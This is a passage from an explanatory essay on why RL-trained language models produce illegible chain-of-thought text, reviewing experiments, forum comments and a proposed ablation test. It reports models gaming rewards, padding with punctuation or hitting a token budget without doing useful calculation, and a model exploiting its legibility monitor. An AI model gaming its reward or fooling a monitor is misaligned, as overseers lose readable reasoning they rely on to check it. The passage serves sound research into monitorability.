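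The card puzzle transcript looks most like shorthand. A fragment such as "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL" seems to record that three cards now fill all the temporary spaces, which a player needs to know. The strings of skulls and the scream probably add nothing. But a transcript can't show whether the model would have done worse in plain English, and compact notation would help even a person keep track of many moves.

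Experiments with small models point towards the by-product explanation. The LessWrong post *exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, from an autumn 2025 research programme, describes attempts to produce illegible reasoning deliberately. The researchers trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which had already learned to imitate R1, on mathematics problems under several kinds of pressure.

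Making word choice during training much more random, and adding a bonus for improbable text, led the models to produce more and more nonsense words while accuracy stayed stable or rose. In nearly every example, the reasoning needed for the answer was still there in plain language between the nonsense words, which the models seemed to have learned to work around. Several of the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate runs. Chance would probably have produced different words each time, so something in the starting model must have favoured these.

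A model rewarded directly for moving away from its original way of writing often solved the problem in clear language and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks, an easy way to make the text different without harming the answer. When its word choice was less random, the model usually stayed fully legible despite the same reward.

If illegible text is a shorthand, pressure to be brief should encourage it. The researchers tested this with a reward of

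1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus 0.002 × |token budget − tokens used|

so that missing the budget by 500 tokens cancelled the benefit of a right answer. With a budget of 50 tokens, the model eventually stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its response to hit exactly 50. A gentler version, with budgets that shrank over time, brought the average down to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The remaining reasoning was generally legible. No working shorthand appeared, though a larger model might be able to invent one.

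Pressure to write more can also produce bad text. A commenter on the post trained a 4-billion-parameter model to forecast events, and its reasoning naturally became shorter because it couldn't make much progress on the task. When the commenter penalised it for straying far from 1,000 tokens, it began writing strange, rambling sentences, and a target of 1,600 produced gibberish. A looser target of around 600 left the reasoning normal. The odd language looks like padding in this case, but this is only an anecdote because the commenter had lost the logs.

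Another commenter expects that a model trained for longer would start to use nonsense already in its text. This by-product could then become a shorthand, which short experiments would miss.

"Useful" also has two meanings here, a distinction made in the discussion under nostalgebraist's note. Illegible text may help more than no text but less than a clear version of the same reasoning. Developers have to choose between readability and accuracy only if the illegible text works better than the clear version. DeepSeek came closest to testing this when it compared results with and without the language reward, and it found little or no advantage from mixing languages.

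To test whether the strange passages help the model solve problems, the post proposes training one copy of the original model on the full chains of thought and another on the same chains with those passages removed. If the second copy solved fewer problems, the passages had probably contributed something. Deleting the passages and letting the model continue would be a less reliable test, because the edited text would be unlike anything the model normally writes, and accuracy might fall even if the passages were meaningless.

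Rewarding legibility directly would again let a model exploit a faulty judge. The post cites an earlier attempt in which a model trained with RL easily exploited the model monitoring its legibility. DeepSeek's count of words in one language is harder to exploit, but only because it measures so little of what makes reasoning readable.
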